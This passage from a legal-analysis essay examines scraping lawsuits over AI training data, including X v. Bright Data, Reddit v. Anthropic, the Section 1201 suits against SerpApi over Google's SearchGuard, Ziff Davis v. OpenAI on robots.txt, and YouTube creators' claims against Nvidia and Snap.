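X still could not stop anyone from copying the posts themselves. It had argued that its heavy spending on collecting and organising the data gave it an interest of its own. Judge Alsup compared X to a historian who assembles other people's quotations and raw facts into a book. If a second historian takes only the quotations and facts, the first may feel cheated, but copyright law does not reward effort alone. The judge saw no reason why the larger size of X's collection should change the answer.

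X also argued that scraping harmed its users' privacy. California law can require X to delete a person's data, but X cannot delete copies that scrapers have already sold. X said that it vetted its data customers, while Bright Data appeared willing to sell to anyone. The judge replied that these were reasons to bring a privacy claim, which X had not done. Bright Data argued that X was the greater threat to privacy because it sold access to information that users thought was private and did not let them opt out of many uses of it, including for its AI chatbots.

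The privacy argument deserves more serious consideration than it got in this case. People who post publicly on X may not expect a company to store their posts indefinitely and resell them after they have deleted the originals. But X's proposed remedy would have made X the only seller of the posts rather than ending their resale.

Judge Alsup kept rejecting X's copying claims, but his ruling on access gave X another possible way to recover money for scraped data. X said that without Bright Data's tools, Bright Data's customers would have had to pay X for its API. Bright Data replied that the API fees were charges for data, which copyright law prevented X from claiming. Alsup let X seek the fees as damages for unauthorised access, reasoning that customers who could not reach the site could not have scraped it. If that theory had succeeded, X could have recovered the price of data that it had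 no right to monopolise. Alsup acknowledged that the theory might fail once the facts were known.

McCarthy notes that platforms have a more general advantage, since a scraper usually has to defeat every claim to avoid a court order. Preemption removed X's broadest contract claim, but Bright Data still faced the access-related contract claims, along with claims for trespass, fraud and violations of three statutes.

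### The "public-square data" counterclaims

In December 2024, Bright Data countersued X under federal antitrust law and several state laws. It accused X of monopolising a market in "public-square data", which includes posts that X displays publicly but does not own.

Bright Data objected first to how X's terms affected X's customers. The terms forbade users to help others break the rules, and X interpreted this as a ban on buying X data from scrapers. Bright Data argued that because the terms were written to bind everyone who used the site, they worked as exclusive contracts covering nearly the whole market. A company might be willing to buy from Bright Data but fear that X would sue it or cut off its account.

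The rest of the complaint concerned xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, after he bought X. Bright Data alleged that X changed its terms so that it could feed users' posts to xAI's chatbot, Grok, while forbidding other companies to scrape them, and that X had also sharply raised the price of its data subscriptions. On this account, the scraping ban gave xAI training data that its competitors could not get on the same terms. Bright Data added that in May 2024 xAI had asked to use its proxies and scraping tools on other companies' websites, some of which had terms much like X's.

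X asked Judge Alsup to dismiss the counterclaims, arguing that antitrust law does not force an online service to open its systems to rivals and scrapers, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Looks to Beat AI Antitrust Claims From Israeli Data Company* (2025). X also said it did not owe its competitors a "free ride" on a platform it had paid to build. The argument is substantial because US courts rarely make a company deal with its competitors, partly because companies may invest less if they have to share the results. Judge Chen had also dismissed hiQ's "essential facilities" claim years earlier. X pays to store and serve the posts, and Bright Data contributes nothing to that cost.

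However, the argument does not fully answer the complaint about customers, because a company that declines to supply a competitor is in a stronger legal position than one that stops its customers from buying from that competitor. In April 2025, Judge Alsup largely refused to dismiss the counterclaims. According to MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025), his reasoning focused on the restrictions on customers. He noted that the terms barred X's data customers, or any other user, from ever buying from a business that scraped X's public pages. The terms also set liquidated damages, which are sums fixed in advance for breaking a contract. He found it plausible that nobody bound by such terms would buy from Bright Data or any other scraper.

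The case he allowed to continue also covered the benefit to xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025). But Bright Data had yet to prove any of this, and it would have faced difficult questions at trial. It needed to show that public-square data is a distinct market. If AI developers can easily use posts from Reddit, Facebook or other sites instead, X may have little power to raise prices or exclude anyone. McCarthy thought X was obviously acting in part to suppress competition, but doubted that X and Bright Data compete in the same market or that the complaint fits the kinds of antitrust claim that usually succeed.

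X sought permission for an immediate appeal. It complained that the counterclaims had turned a simple case into a "sprawling" one covering four US and global markets, according to MLex's *X Corp. reply supports quick appeal on US antitrust claims* (2025). MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025) reports that three weeks later the two companies told the judge they had settled in principle. He paused the case while they completed the agreement. No court decided whether X had a monopoly, whether its restrictions on customers were lawful, or whether scrapers cost it $100 million a year.

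A start-up challenging the same terms would have to bring the antitrust case again and pay experts to define markets and measure market power.

### How other courts treat contracts that forbid copying

Judge Alsup's preemption ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. He acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had not ruled on the question, and because the case settled, it will not do so in this case. Judge Chen had decided Meta's contract claim without considering preemption.

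Judge Alsup had no decision from his own appeals court to follow, so he borrowed part of his test from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In *In re Jackson* (2020), the rapper 50 Cent had sued another rapper, Rick Ross, for using his voice and stage name on a mixtape. The Second Circuit asked whether 50 Cent's state-law right to control the use of his identity served a substantial interest distinct from those copyright law protects. It found that his claim was really an attempt to control the use of a copyrighted recording. Judge Alsup said much the same of X's claims, though *Jackson* concerned a performer's identity and involved no terms of service.

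The Second Circuit has also ruled on a website's terms, in a case that resembles X's. Genius, which generally does not own the song lyrics it publishes, sued Google for displaying lyrics allegedly copied from its site in breach of its terms. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted the contract claim, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. The judges used express preemption, asking whether anything in the contract claim made it different in kind from a copyright claim. The same court had held in 2012 that a promise to pay for an idea can meet that test, but it found that a promise not to copy lyrics did not.

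Genius and X both lost, but the two courts' approaches could produce different results in other cases. The Second Circuit looks at what each contractual promise adds to copyright, so a platform might do better there with terms that require payment for bulk access than with a plain ban on copying. Judge Alsup looked at the practical effect of X's terms on authors, fair users and the public domain. A fee would not have satisfied him, because X's demand for payment was one of his main objections. The Genius decision is a summary order, so it does not set binding precedent.

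The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, is more willing to enforce contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), it enforced a licence that came with a telephone directory on CD-ROM and prohibited commercial use. Copyright did not protect the listings, so they were the kind of material Judge Alsup wanted to keep free. The Seventh Circuit reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, restricts only those who accept it. Several other appeals courts have followed that reasoning.

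Judge Alsup answered that X's terms are meant to bind hundreds of millions of people, which makes them more like a law than a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. This is in some tension with his earlier finding that the terms bound Bright Data partly because it was sophisticated and knew what they said, though knowing the terms did not give Bright Data a chance to negotiate them. He also pointed out that *ProCD* itself had left open the possibility that copyright law could override some contracts.

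Judges have since considered preemption again in Reddit's lawsuits over its users' posts. Until an appeals court settles the matter, a developer cannot assume that the California ruling will protect it elsewhere. The developer may also be unable to choose the court, because platforms' terms often specify where disputes must be heard and which state's law applies.

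## Reddit v. Anthropic and the sale of access to user posts

Reddit is a discussion site with hundreds of thousands of forums, whose members write under pseudonyms and vote each other's posts up or down. On June 4, 2025, it sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in California Superior Court in San Francisco. It is seeking damages and an injunction, according to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*. Reddit sells Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts, and it says Anthropic took the same material without paying.

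### What Reddit says Anthropic did

Some of Reddit's evidence comes from Anthropic's research. In December 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, its researchers published a paper on training language models to follow human preferences. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025), which restates the complaint, describes how the researchers paired Reddit comment threads and marked the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as the better one. They prepared 1.1 million pairs, from which a model could learn what kind of reply people like. Copyright does not protect vote counts, so Reddit users could not have licensed them.

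In July 2024, after Reddit's chief executive publicly complained, an Anthropic spokesperson said Reddit had been on its crawler's block list since mid-May. Reddit says its logs show that Anthropic's bots accessed the site more than 100,000 times in the following months. It also accuses Anthropic of ignoring robots.txt and evading limits on requests per IP address, according to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*.

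A hundred thousand requests is not many. Common Crawl fetches that many pages from across the web in about a minute, and The Star's *Reddit sues AI startup Anthropic for allegedly using data without permission* (2025) notes that the figure includes failed attempts. If the logs are right, they are better evidence that Anthropic's statement was false than that the company copied much of Reddit afterwards. Reddit also quotes output from Claude saying that its training included Reddit data. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can't look up its training data and may produce a plausible answer instead. Anthropic told reporters that it disagreed with Reddit's claims and would defend itself "vigorously".

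### Five claims and no copyright

Reddit's contract claim relies on its User Agreement, which prohibits scraping the site or using its content commercially without Reddit's written consent. Reddit says every visitor, human or bot, accepts the agreement by using the site. It claims to have lost licence fees, paid more for servers and become less able to protect its users' privacy.

Reddit's trespass claim concerns its servers. Reddit pays content delivery networks, which store copies of its pages close to readers, by the amount they deliver, so each bot request costs it money. But California's trespass rule requires real impairment of the system, which may be hard to show for a site with over 100 million users a day. Reddit also describes the harm more vaguely than X did in its case against Bright Data. Reddit says large-scale scraping "can degrade service quality", while X described server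 failures and put a price on the extra capacity.

Reddit also claims unjust enrichment in case the court finds no contract, arguing that Anthropic saved the fee its competitors paid. The unfair competition claim repeats some of the other accusations and adds an allegation that Anthropic falsely said it had stopped scraping Reddit.

The fifth claim, tortious interference, concerns deleted posts. Reddit promises its users control over their posts. It requires companies that license its data to connect to a "Compliance API", which notifies them when a user deletes something so that they can delete it too. Anthropic is not connected to it, which Reddit says prevents it from keeping its promise to users. Reddit also counts Anthropic's refusal to sign a licence as part of the interference, which is a difficulty for the claim because companies are normally free to turn down a contract.

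Reddit made no copyright claim because its users keep the copyright in what they write. It told the court that it "is not claiming any copyright ownership rights to the data itself". Leaving copyright out also gives Reddit a tactical advantage, since fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, said that Reddit wanted to avoid "a pure copyright fight because those claims are harder to prove", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. Anthropic answered that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims under other names.

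### The fight over which court

In July 2025, Anthropic moved the case to federal court. A defendant can do this if the plaintiff's claim arises under federal law, but not merely because the defendant has a federal defence. Anthropic argued that four of the five claims were, wholly or partly, copyright claims in substance, but accepted that the fifth, for trespass, was not. The companies tried mediation in August without success, and Reddit then asked the federal court to send the case back.

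Anthropic cited Judge Alsup's ruling that copyright law preempted X's claims over copied posts. Reddit replied that Alsup had treated preemption as a defence, which a state court can also consider. To stay in federal court, Anthropic needed to show "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which federal law replaces a state claim so thoroughly that courts treat the claim as federal from the start. It also had to overcome a presumption that doubtful cases belong in state court.

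Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back on March 30, 2026. She agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's content is the kind of work copyright covers, but she found that every claim involved something more than copying, such as the contract's limits on access, the burden on servers or Reddit's privacy promises to its users.

Parts of her order read like a victory for Reddit on the facts, including her statement that the two companies "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement". But *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) explains that she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain", though he agreed with the judge that the User Agreement lets bots onto the site but does not allow scraping.

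The order may still encourage other platforms to sue. When Reddit sued, McCarthy (2025) expressed surprise in *Reddit Challenges Anthropic’s Scraping to Create Generative AI Models (Guest Blog Post)* that AI training had led to so few scraping lawsuits. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* suggests that more plaintiffs may now bring claims like Reddit's in state courts, alongside federal copyright claims.

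Anthropic raised preemption again in state court in June 2026, this time as a defence. Its demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss, also argues that Reddit has not alleged enough facts to support any claim (MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026)). Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on August 12, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). He seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule, Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*.

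Privacy may be Reddit's best argument for avoiding the X ruling, since Judge Alsup left open a claim that protects users' privacy. Reddit wants to be paid, as X did, but it can cite the deletion duties in its licences to support such a claim. Its other claims look less secure. The same month, a federal judge in New York held that copyright law preempted unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims in Reddit's separate suit over search results, according to *Judge* (Mealey's, 2026).

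### What Google and OpenAI bought

Reddit announced its deal with Google in February 2024, on the day it filed to go public. The deal lets Google use Reddit posts to train AI models and improve products such as search, and lets Reddit use Google's AI models to improve its own search, according to Hamilton's *Reddit strikes $60 million deal allowing Google to train AI models*. Neither company disclosed the terms, but Engadget's *Reddit is licensing its content to Google* cites Bloomberg and Reuters reports that the deal is worth about $60 million a year.

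OpenAI signed a licence a few months later. The usual figure for it, $70 million a year, is only an estimate. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI may pay Reddit $70M for licensing deal* starts from Reddit's statement that AI licences bring in about 10% of its revenue, which was $1.3 billion in 2024. Subtracting Google's $60 million from the resulting $130 million leaves $70 million for OpenAI, assuming nobody else was paying. The result depends heavily on rounding. If the true share was 9%, OpenAI paid about $57 million, and if it was 11%, about $83 million.

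Reddit says its commercial licences restrict how buyers may use the posts and require them to honour deletions. Reddit can use the Compliance API to tell Google to remove a deleted post from its stored data, but that does not remove whatever a model has already learned from the post. To be sure of removing that, Google would have to retrain the model without the post.

The Information lists similar deals by the image libraries Shutterstock and Freepik, the blogging services Tumblr and WordPress, and several news organisations. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI would pay News Corp, the Journal's owner, more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. In 2025, the Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. On these figures, Reddit earns more a year from Google than either publisher does from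 its deal. News Corp and The New York Times own most of what they license and pay people to produce it, whereas Reddit's users write for free and volunteers moderate the forums.

Reddit may have gained traffic as well as money from the two deals. Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) reports that the site's traffic has surged since then, although the timing does not show that the licences caused the increase.

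### What the same licence would cost a newcomer

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so it takes in $60 million roughly every hour and a half. For a new company, the same fee could be prohibitive. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in its first large funding round. If it had spent all of that on Reddit's posts at Google's price, the money would have lasted about two years.

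Nonprofit labs would also struggle to pay for access. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced support worth $152 million over five years for Ai2, a Seattle institute that builds fully open models. That is about $30 million a year, or half of what Google reportedly pays Reddit for access to user posts.

Reddit might well charge a small buyer less, and Google's fee covers search as well as training. When Search Engine Land made its estimate, the only buyers it knew of were Google and OpenAI. Reddit said in 2024 that access to its API remained free for non-commercial use. A university might therefore get some posts free, but that would not necessarily allow it to train a model on them and release the model for companies to use.

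Anthropic is no longer a small company, so an order to pay would not keep it out of the market. When it used Reddit comments in 2021, its first year, Reddit had not yet sold a licence to Google or OpenAI. If Reddit wins, a start-up that wants to repeat the 2021 research will need Reddit's permission, and probably a budget for it. The start-up could do without Reddit's data, as the makers of Apertus did without any licences, but it would lose a large collection of conversations that readers have already ranked.

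### Charging by the page

Two newer schemes could let sites sell access without negotiating a contract with each developer. In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for many sites, began testing "pay per crawl", which lets a site owner set a price per request. If a crawler requests a page without offering to pay, Cloudflare refuses and states the price, which the crawler can accept in a second request. Cloudflare collects the payment and passes it to the site.

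Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that launched in September 2025 with Reddit among its early supporters, lets a site link from its robots.txt file to a machine-readable file of its terms. The site can ask for credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. A nonprofit, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for many sites at once, as music-rights societies do for songwriters. Like the rest of robots.txt, the terms do not block crawlers, so a site needs another way to stop those that do not pay.

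Neither scheme is sure to help small sites. If a home-repair forum with 100,000 pages charged a tenth of a cent per page, it would earn $100 each time a crawler copied the whole site. At that price, a collection as big as Common Crawl's August 2026 release would cost $2.14 million. If the price were ten times higher, the forum would still earn only $1,000 per crawl, but the collection would cost over $21 million. Prices high enough to matter to a small site could therefore make a broad crawl unaffordable for a small developer.

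### Who should be able to sell the posts

Reddit argues that it pays to store and serve the posts, and that a developer should not profit from that work without paying. In its motion, Reddit compares Anthropic to someone who steals books from a bookshop, which is unlawful even if he could lawfully have used the same books had he acquired them properly. The comparison is imperfect because the shop loses the books, while Reddit still has the posts.

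Reddit's argument about users is stronger. Someone who describes an illness in a support forum may later regret it and delete the post. A licensee has agreed to delete its copy too, but a scraper has made no such agreement. Anthropic's refusal to accept those terms therefore matters to that person even if she does not care who gets paid.

Critics object that Reddit is charging for writing it does not own. In Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick complains of companies that "wall off the open internet and set up toll booths", although he was writing about Reddit's suit over search results, not its suit against Anthropic. A user who wants an open-source project to train on her Reddit posts has to send it copies herself, because Reddit's terms forbid the project to scrape them. The project would still lack the replies, which belong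 to other people.

The deletion argument does not depend on charging a fee. Reddit could let any developer copy public posts for free if the developer connected to the Compliance API and obeyed the notices. That would protect people who delete their posts at least as well as the current licences do, but Reddit would lose about a tenth of its revenue.

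## Google and Reddit against SerpApi: whether blocking bots breaks a copyright lock

A company can collect text from Reddit posts without visiting Reddit, because Google's results pages show excerpts from many of them. SerpApi, an Austin, Texas, company with about 42 staff, sends automated searches to Google and sells the results. Marketing firms use the results to see how websites rank. Reddit alleges that Perplexity, an AI search company, uses them to collect Reddit posts for the database behind its answers.

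In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, including SerpApi, in federal court in New York. Reddit (2025) alleged that the three scrapers had opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks that July. Google sued SerpApi in California in December.

Both lawsuits rely on Section 1201, which avoids two obstacles that platforms met in earlier cases. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a page open to everyone has no access barrier for the CFAA to protect, but Section 1201 covers locks other than passwords. In X's case against Bright Data, copyright law preempted X's state-law claims over copied posts. That kind of preemption doesn't apply to Section 1201 because it is federal law.

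### What a plaintiff has to show

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998, when film studios were encrypting DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. Someone who breaks the encryption can be liable for doing that, separately from any liability for copying the film.

The statute forbids bypassing access controls, which restrict who can reach a work, and supplying tools to bypass them. For copy controls, which limit what people can do with a work once they have reached it, the statute forbids only supplying the tools.

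A measure "effectively controls access" if it normally requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. "Effectively" refers to how the measure works, so one that is easy to defeat can still qualify. Circumventing a measure means avoiding, bypassing or disabling it without the owner's authority.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's case on July 20, 2026. On July 31, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's Section 1201 claims go ahead. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed an amended version of Google's case on November 9. Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, so neither decided whether SerpApi had broken the law.

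| What the plaintiff must show | Google, in California | Reddit, in New York |
|---|---|---|
| The measure controls access to a copyrighted work | Failed permanently for results with no copyrighted content | Plausible for at least some excerpts |
| The measure has the copyright owner's authority | Not adequately alleged, in July or in November | Adequately alleged |
| The defendant circumvented it | Adequately alleged | Adequately alleged against both SerpApi and Perplexity |
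| The plaintiff is a "person injured" | Yes | Yes |

Google and Reddit own little of the content in dispute, but that did not stop either case. Unlike an infringement claim, a Section 1201 claim is open to "any person injured", and both judges read those words to include companies that merely host or display a work. Judge Engelmayer wrote that Reddit "epitomizes" the online marketplace for copyrighted works that Congress wanted to promote, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). He found it plausible that Reddit was injured in three ways: getting past SearchGuard harmed its copyrights in the posts it wrote itself, Perplexity had less reason to buy a licence from Reddit if it could get posts through SerpApi, and scraping undermined Reddit's promise that users could delete what they had written about subjects such as addiction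 or fertility.

### How SearchGuard works

Google launched its bot detection system, SearchGuard, in January 2025. When a search arrives from a source that Google does not recognise, SearchGuard sends the browser a short program that requests information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser responds in the background. Software that sends searches in bulk usually cannot respond correctly, so Google withholds the results. Google alleges that SearchGuard stopped SerpApi at first, but that SerpApi soon found a way to make its searches look human, according to PPC Land (2026).

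SerpApi objects that SearchGuard does not control access to anything, because anyone with a browser can read the same pages for free. In its brief, Reddit (2026) replied that every visitor goes through the check, just as passengers who get through airport security quickly have still been screened. Judge Engelmayer sided with Reddit. *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, quotes his comparison of SearchGuard to a facial-recognition system that opens a home's door to residents but not to others.

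The comparison to a house makes SearchGuard sound more selective than it is, because a house has a few residents while Google serves anyone who searches by hand. SearchGuard mostly limits how fast and how much a visitor can collect, rather than who may see the page. But the statute's only test is whether visitors have to go through some process to get in, so the judge's reading fits the text, even if Congress was thinking of DVDs.

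In Meta's case against Bright Data, Judge Chen had said that defeating a CAPTCHA is different from getting past a password. He was deciding whether Bright Data had broken Meta's terms, so his view does not conflict with Judge Engelmayer's. A scraper may therefore violate Section 1201 by defeating a public page's bot detection, even if the CFAA allows it to visit the page.

### Whose work is on the page

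Google did not claim copyright in its results pages. In its first complaint, it described them as public information from around the web, "often" accompanied by a Knowledge Panel, a box of facts and pictures that may include images Google licenses. Judge Gonzalez Rogers took this to mean that some results contain copyrighted material and others do not. SearchGuard does not control access to a copyrighted work when the results contain none, so she permanently dismissed that part of the case.

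Google could not easily improve on this description, because to win it has to argue that its results are full of other people's copyrighted work, which Google itself copies and displays. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) quotes Meredith Rose of the nonprofit Public Knowledge, who said that Google's side had "talked themselves into a little bit of a corner".

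Rijo (2026) reports in *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* that Google filed an amended complaint on August 10 and dropped its theories about Shopping and Maps. In its second motion to dismiss, SerpApi (2026) pointed out that the only examples of protected content in the amended complaint were photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays. The Ruth photograph dates from 1921 and is in the public domain.

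Reddit had an easier task, because forum posts are usually original writing. SerpApi argued that the few sentences Google shows are too short for copyright protection. Judge Engelmayer replied that the rule against protecting short phrases applies to names, titles and slogans of about one to four words. One of Reddit's examples calls the Village Vanguard, a New York jazz club, "hallowed ground" and recommends albums recorded there. Engelmayer found it plausible that at least some of the excerpts were creative enough for protection, but did not rule on each one.

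The two rulings are compatible on this point because Reddit sued only over results that contain its material. But the California ruling protects scrapers less than it first appears to, because a scraper cannot tell before it searches whether the results page will include a copyrighted excerpt or picture. A company that sends millions of searches will almost certainly reach some protected works.

### Whose permission SearchGuard needs

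Google still had a possible claim over the material it licenses, if it could show that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. In its first complaint, Google said only that it had licences. Judge Gonzalez Rogers would not infer that the owners had also authorised Google to block bots from their work, because she had not seen the terms of the licences.

The amended complaint named four sources of permission. An unnamed licensing partner required Google to safeguard its content against unauthorised access, and an unnamed content provider required Google to prevent third parties from downloading its content. Reddit's licence barred Google from enabling others to extract and sell posts, and Reddit had also asked Google to use technical measures against scrapers. The fourth source was Google's Privacy Policy.

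SerpApi challenged all four. It said Google had quoted none of the three contracts, and that "unauthorized access" might mean hacking into Google's internal servers rather than running automated searches on a public site. It argued that a ban on downloads concerns copying, not access, and that if Google's description of the contract were literally true, Google would break it whenever someone saved a picture. The Privacy Policy describes what Google does with users' data, and SerpApi said it gave Google no rights over anyone's copyrighted work.

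On November 9, Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four sources. She called the allegations about the licensing partner "bare and conclusory", according to Novaknown, although she accepted that owners can give permission without a written contract. Google's best remaining option is probably to quote the contracts it has so far kept confidential. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google had until November 30 to file a third version or lose the case permanently. It is unclear whether Google met the deadline.

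Reddit also had to show authority, although SearchGuard is not its own system. Perplexity (2026) argued that neither Reddit nor its users had any authority over how SearchGuard works. Reddit answered that a novelist who sells an e-book through a large retailer should not lose legal protection because the retailer designed the locks. Judge Engelmayer held that a copyright owner who has broadly authorised measures to control access does not have to approve the particular measure.

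Reddit described how permission passed from its users to Google. Users license their posts to Reddit under its User Agreement, which incorporates a policy promising that Reddit will license posts only where it can put "meaningful protections" in place. Reddit said its contract required Google to follow Reddit's restrictions and protect the posts. Judge Engelmayer contrasted these details with Google's first complaint, which gave no licence terms.

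That explains why Reddit succeeded where Google had failed in July, but not why Google failed again in November. By then Google was relying on the same Reddit contract and quoted Reddit's description of the arrangement from the New York case. One reason may be that Reddit was describing permission it had given, including for tens of thousands of posts it wrote itself, while Google was describing permission it had received from a company that does not own most of the posts. The judges also seem to disagree about how far a general duty to protect content implies permission to block bots, and because both are trial judges, neither has to follow the other.

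SerpApi's strongest objection on authority applies to both cases. Users license Reddit to copy, adapt, distribute and display their posts, but the licence does not mention access controls. Reddit also tells users that anyone can view most of the site without an account. Users have probably never heard of SearchGuard, and some may be glad for any search engine to find their posts. In the New York case, SerpApi can now demand to see Reddit's contract with Google, which may show more clearly what Reddit authorised.

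### Companies that use someone else's scraper

Judge Engelmayer held that Perplexity could have circumvented SearchGuard even though it did not build SerpApi's software, because it allegedly chose the settings and ran the searches. An AI developer that rents a scraping tool therefore cannot assume that only the toolmaker is liable. A developer that buys a finished dataset may be safer, since it has not run any searches.

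The judge dismissed a claim that SerpApi had supplied tools for defeating copy controls, because SearchGuard does not limit what people do with the results once they have them. The judge also found that copyright law preempted two of Reddit's state-law claims, but allowed a third, which alleges that the two companies conspired to get past SearchGuard.

Appeals courts disagree about whether getting past an access control is unlawful only if it has some connection to copyright infringement. Judge Engelmayer left the question open because he found that Reddit had alleged a connection. The Ninth Circuit does not require one, so a developer in California could win a fair use defence for training on a text and still be liable for getting past an access control to reach it.

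### What each search could cost

A plaintiff that wins under Section 1201 can ask for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving how much it lost. MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit* quotes Google's estimate that SerpApi sends it "hundreds of millions of artificial search requests each day". Even at 100 million requests a day, SerpApi would owe between $20 billion and $250 billion for a single day if each request counted as one act.

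SerpApi put the minimum damages at $7.06 trillion, according to PPC Land. That is $200 for each of 35.3 billion requests, which matches 100 million requests a day from the start of 2025 until Google sued on December 19. At $2,500 each, the total would be about $88 trillion. In Reddit's complaint, the almost three billion pages would come to nearly $600 billion at $200 each, for the three scrapers together. SerpApi's reported revenue is a few million dollars. At $200 each, damages would reach $5 million after 25,000 requests, which would take about 22 seconds at 100 million requests a day.

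SerpApi treats the $7.06 trillion total as evidence that Congress never meant the statute to cover this kind of scraping. But the total may be absurd only because it counts every request as a separate act. A court could instead count each time SerpApi got past a check, however many searches followed. Neither judge has yet had to decide which way to count.

Google's estimate of the traffic is also hard to reconcile with SerpApi's size. SerpApi charges about $9 to $25 per thousand searches, according to Novaknown. At $9, 100 million paid searches a day would bring in more than $300 million a year, far more than SerpApi reportedly earns. SerpApi may send many requests for each search it sells, or Google's estimate may be too high.

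These rates could also ruin a much smaller collector. A student who got past bot detection 10,000 times to copy a forum's pages could face a claim for $2 million to $25 million. The statute cancels damages against nonprofit educational institutions that had no reason to believe they were breaking the law, but a university that had disguised its crawler might struggle to show that.

### Why ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention

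In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a Section 1201 claim that Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable, brought against OpenAI in New York. Ziff Davis used robots.txt to tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay away, and alleged that GPTBot ignored it. The judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn, according to law.co.il's *U.S. Courts Step-In to Rule on Digital Copyright*. A crawler can open the page without supplying any information or going through any process.

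He added that even if robots.txt were an access control, ignoring it would not be circumvention, because a defendant has to actively defeat a measure, as a burglar or hacker does. Sookman (2025), a copyright lawyer, calls this the first ruling on the point in AI copyright litigation. Other claims by Ziff Davis, including one for contributory copyright infringement, survived.

On this reasoning, a developer whose crawler gives its real name and ignores robots.txt does not violate Section 1201, while one that disguises its crawler to get past a block may. The case is harder to classify if a site's server refuses every request from a crawler that calls itself GPTBot but would let the same crawler in under another name. Reddit alleges that SerpApi used false browser details, but as one part of a larger effort to defeat SearchGuard. A false name by itself might not be enough to violate Section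 1201.

### Copying YouTube videos for training

Video creators have sued AI developers directly under Section 1201. YouTube video company Ted Entertainment and other creators sued Nvidia in November 2025 and Snap in January 2026. *Snap latest to face US DMCA circumvention claim for AI training* (Whitford, 2026) describes the Snap suit as one of a string of similar cases. A second proposed class action against Snap, *Chmura v. Snap* (2026), followed in February. The plaintiffs allege that the companies bypassed YouTube's protections to download video files in bulk and train AI on them.

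These plaintiffs own videos they posted, so they should find it easier than Google did to show authority. In its complaint against Snap, Ted Entertainment (2026) says that creators authorise and instruct YouTube to protect their videos, and that this protection is a major reason they upload there.

The creators' main difficulty is that anyone can watch the videos for free, which suggests that YouTube's protection is a copy control. Section 1201 forbids supplying tools to get past a copy control, but not the act of getting past one. Nvidia relies on this distinction, according to MLex's *Nvidia moves to dismiss US claims over scraping of YouTube* (2026). The company argues that a ban on getting past copy controls would have obstructed copying that fair use permits. Judge Edward Davila scheduled a hearing on Nvidia's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026) for May 28.

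Courts have let claims about the same YouTube protection proceed in two other cases. One of them, *Cordova v. Huneault*, is a dispute between YouTube creators over clips downloaded for commentary videos and does not involve AI. Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi held that YouTube's "rolling cipher", which is meant to prevent downloads, qualifies as an access control even though the videos are free to watch (Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA*).

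The second case does concern AI training. Record companies sued Uncharted Labs, the developer of the AI music generator Udio, over recordings it allegedly took from YouTube. The court relied on the DVD cases, in which buyers could watch a film only on a licensed player. The comparison seems reasonable, since YouTube also lets people watch through an approved player while trying to withhold the file. Loeb & Loeb (2026) reports that Uncharted can argue again that YouTube's cipher controls copying rather than access, once there is evidence of how the cipher works.

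If the creators win, developers will need either permission to get past YouTube's protections or another source of video. Google owns YouTube and already has the files, so it does not have to break any lock to train on them.

### Who gains from the lock

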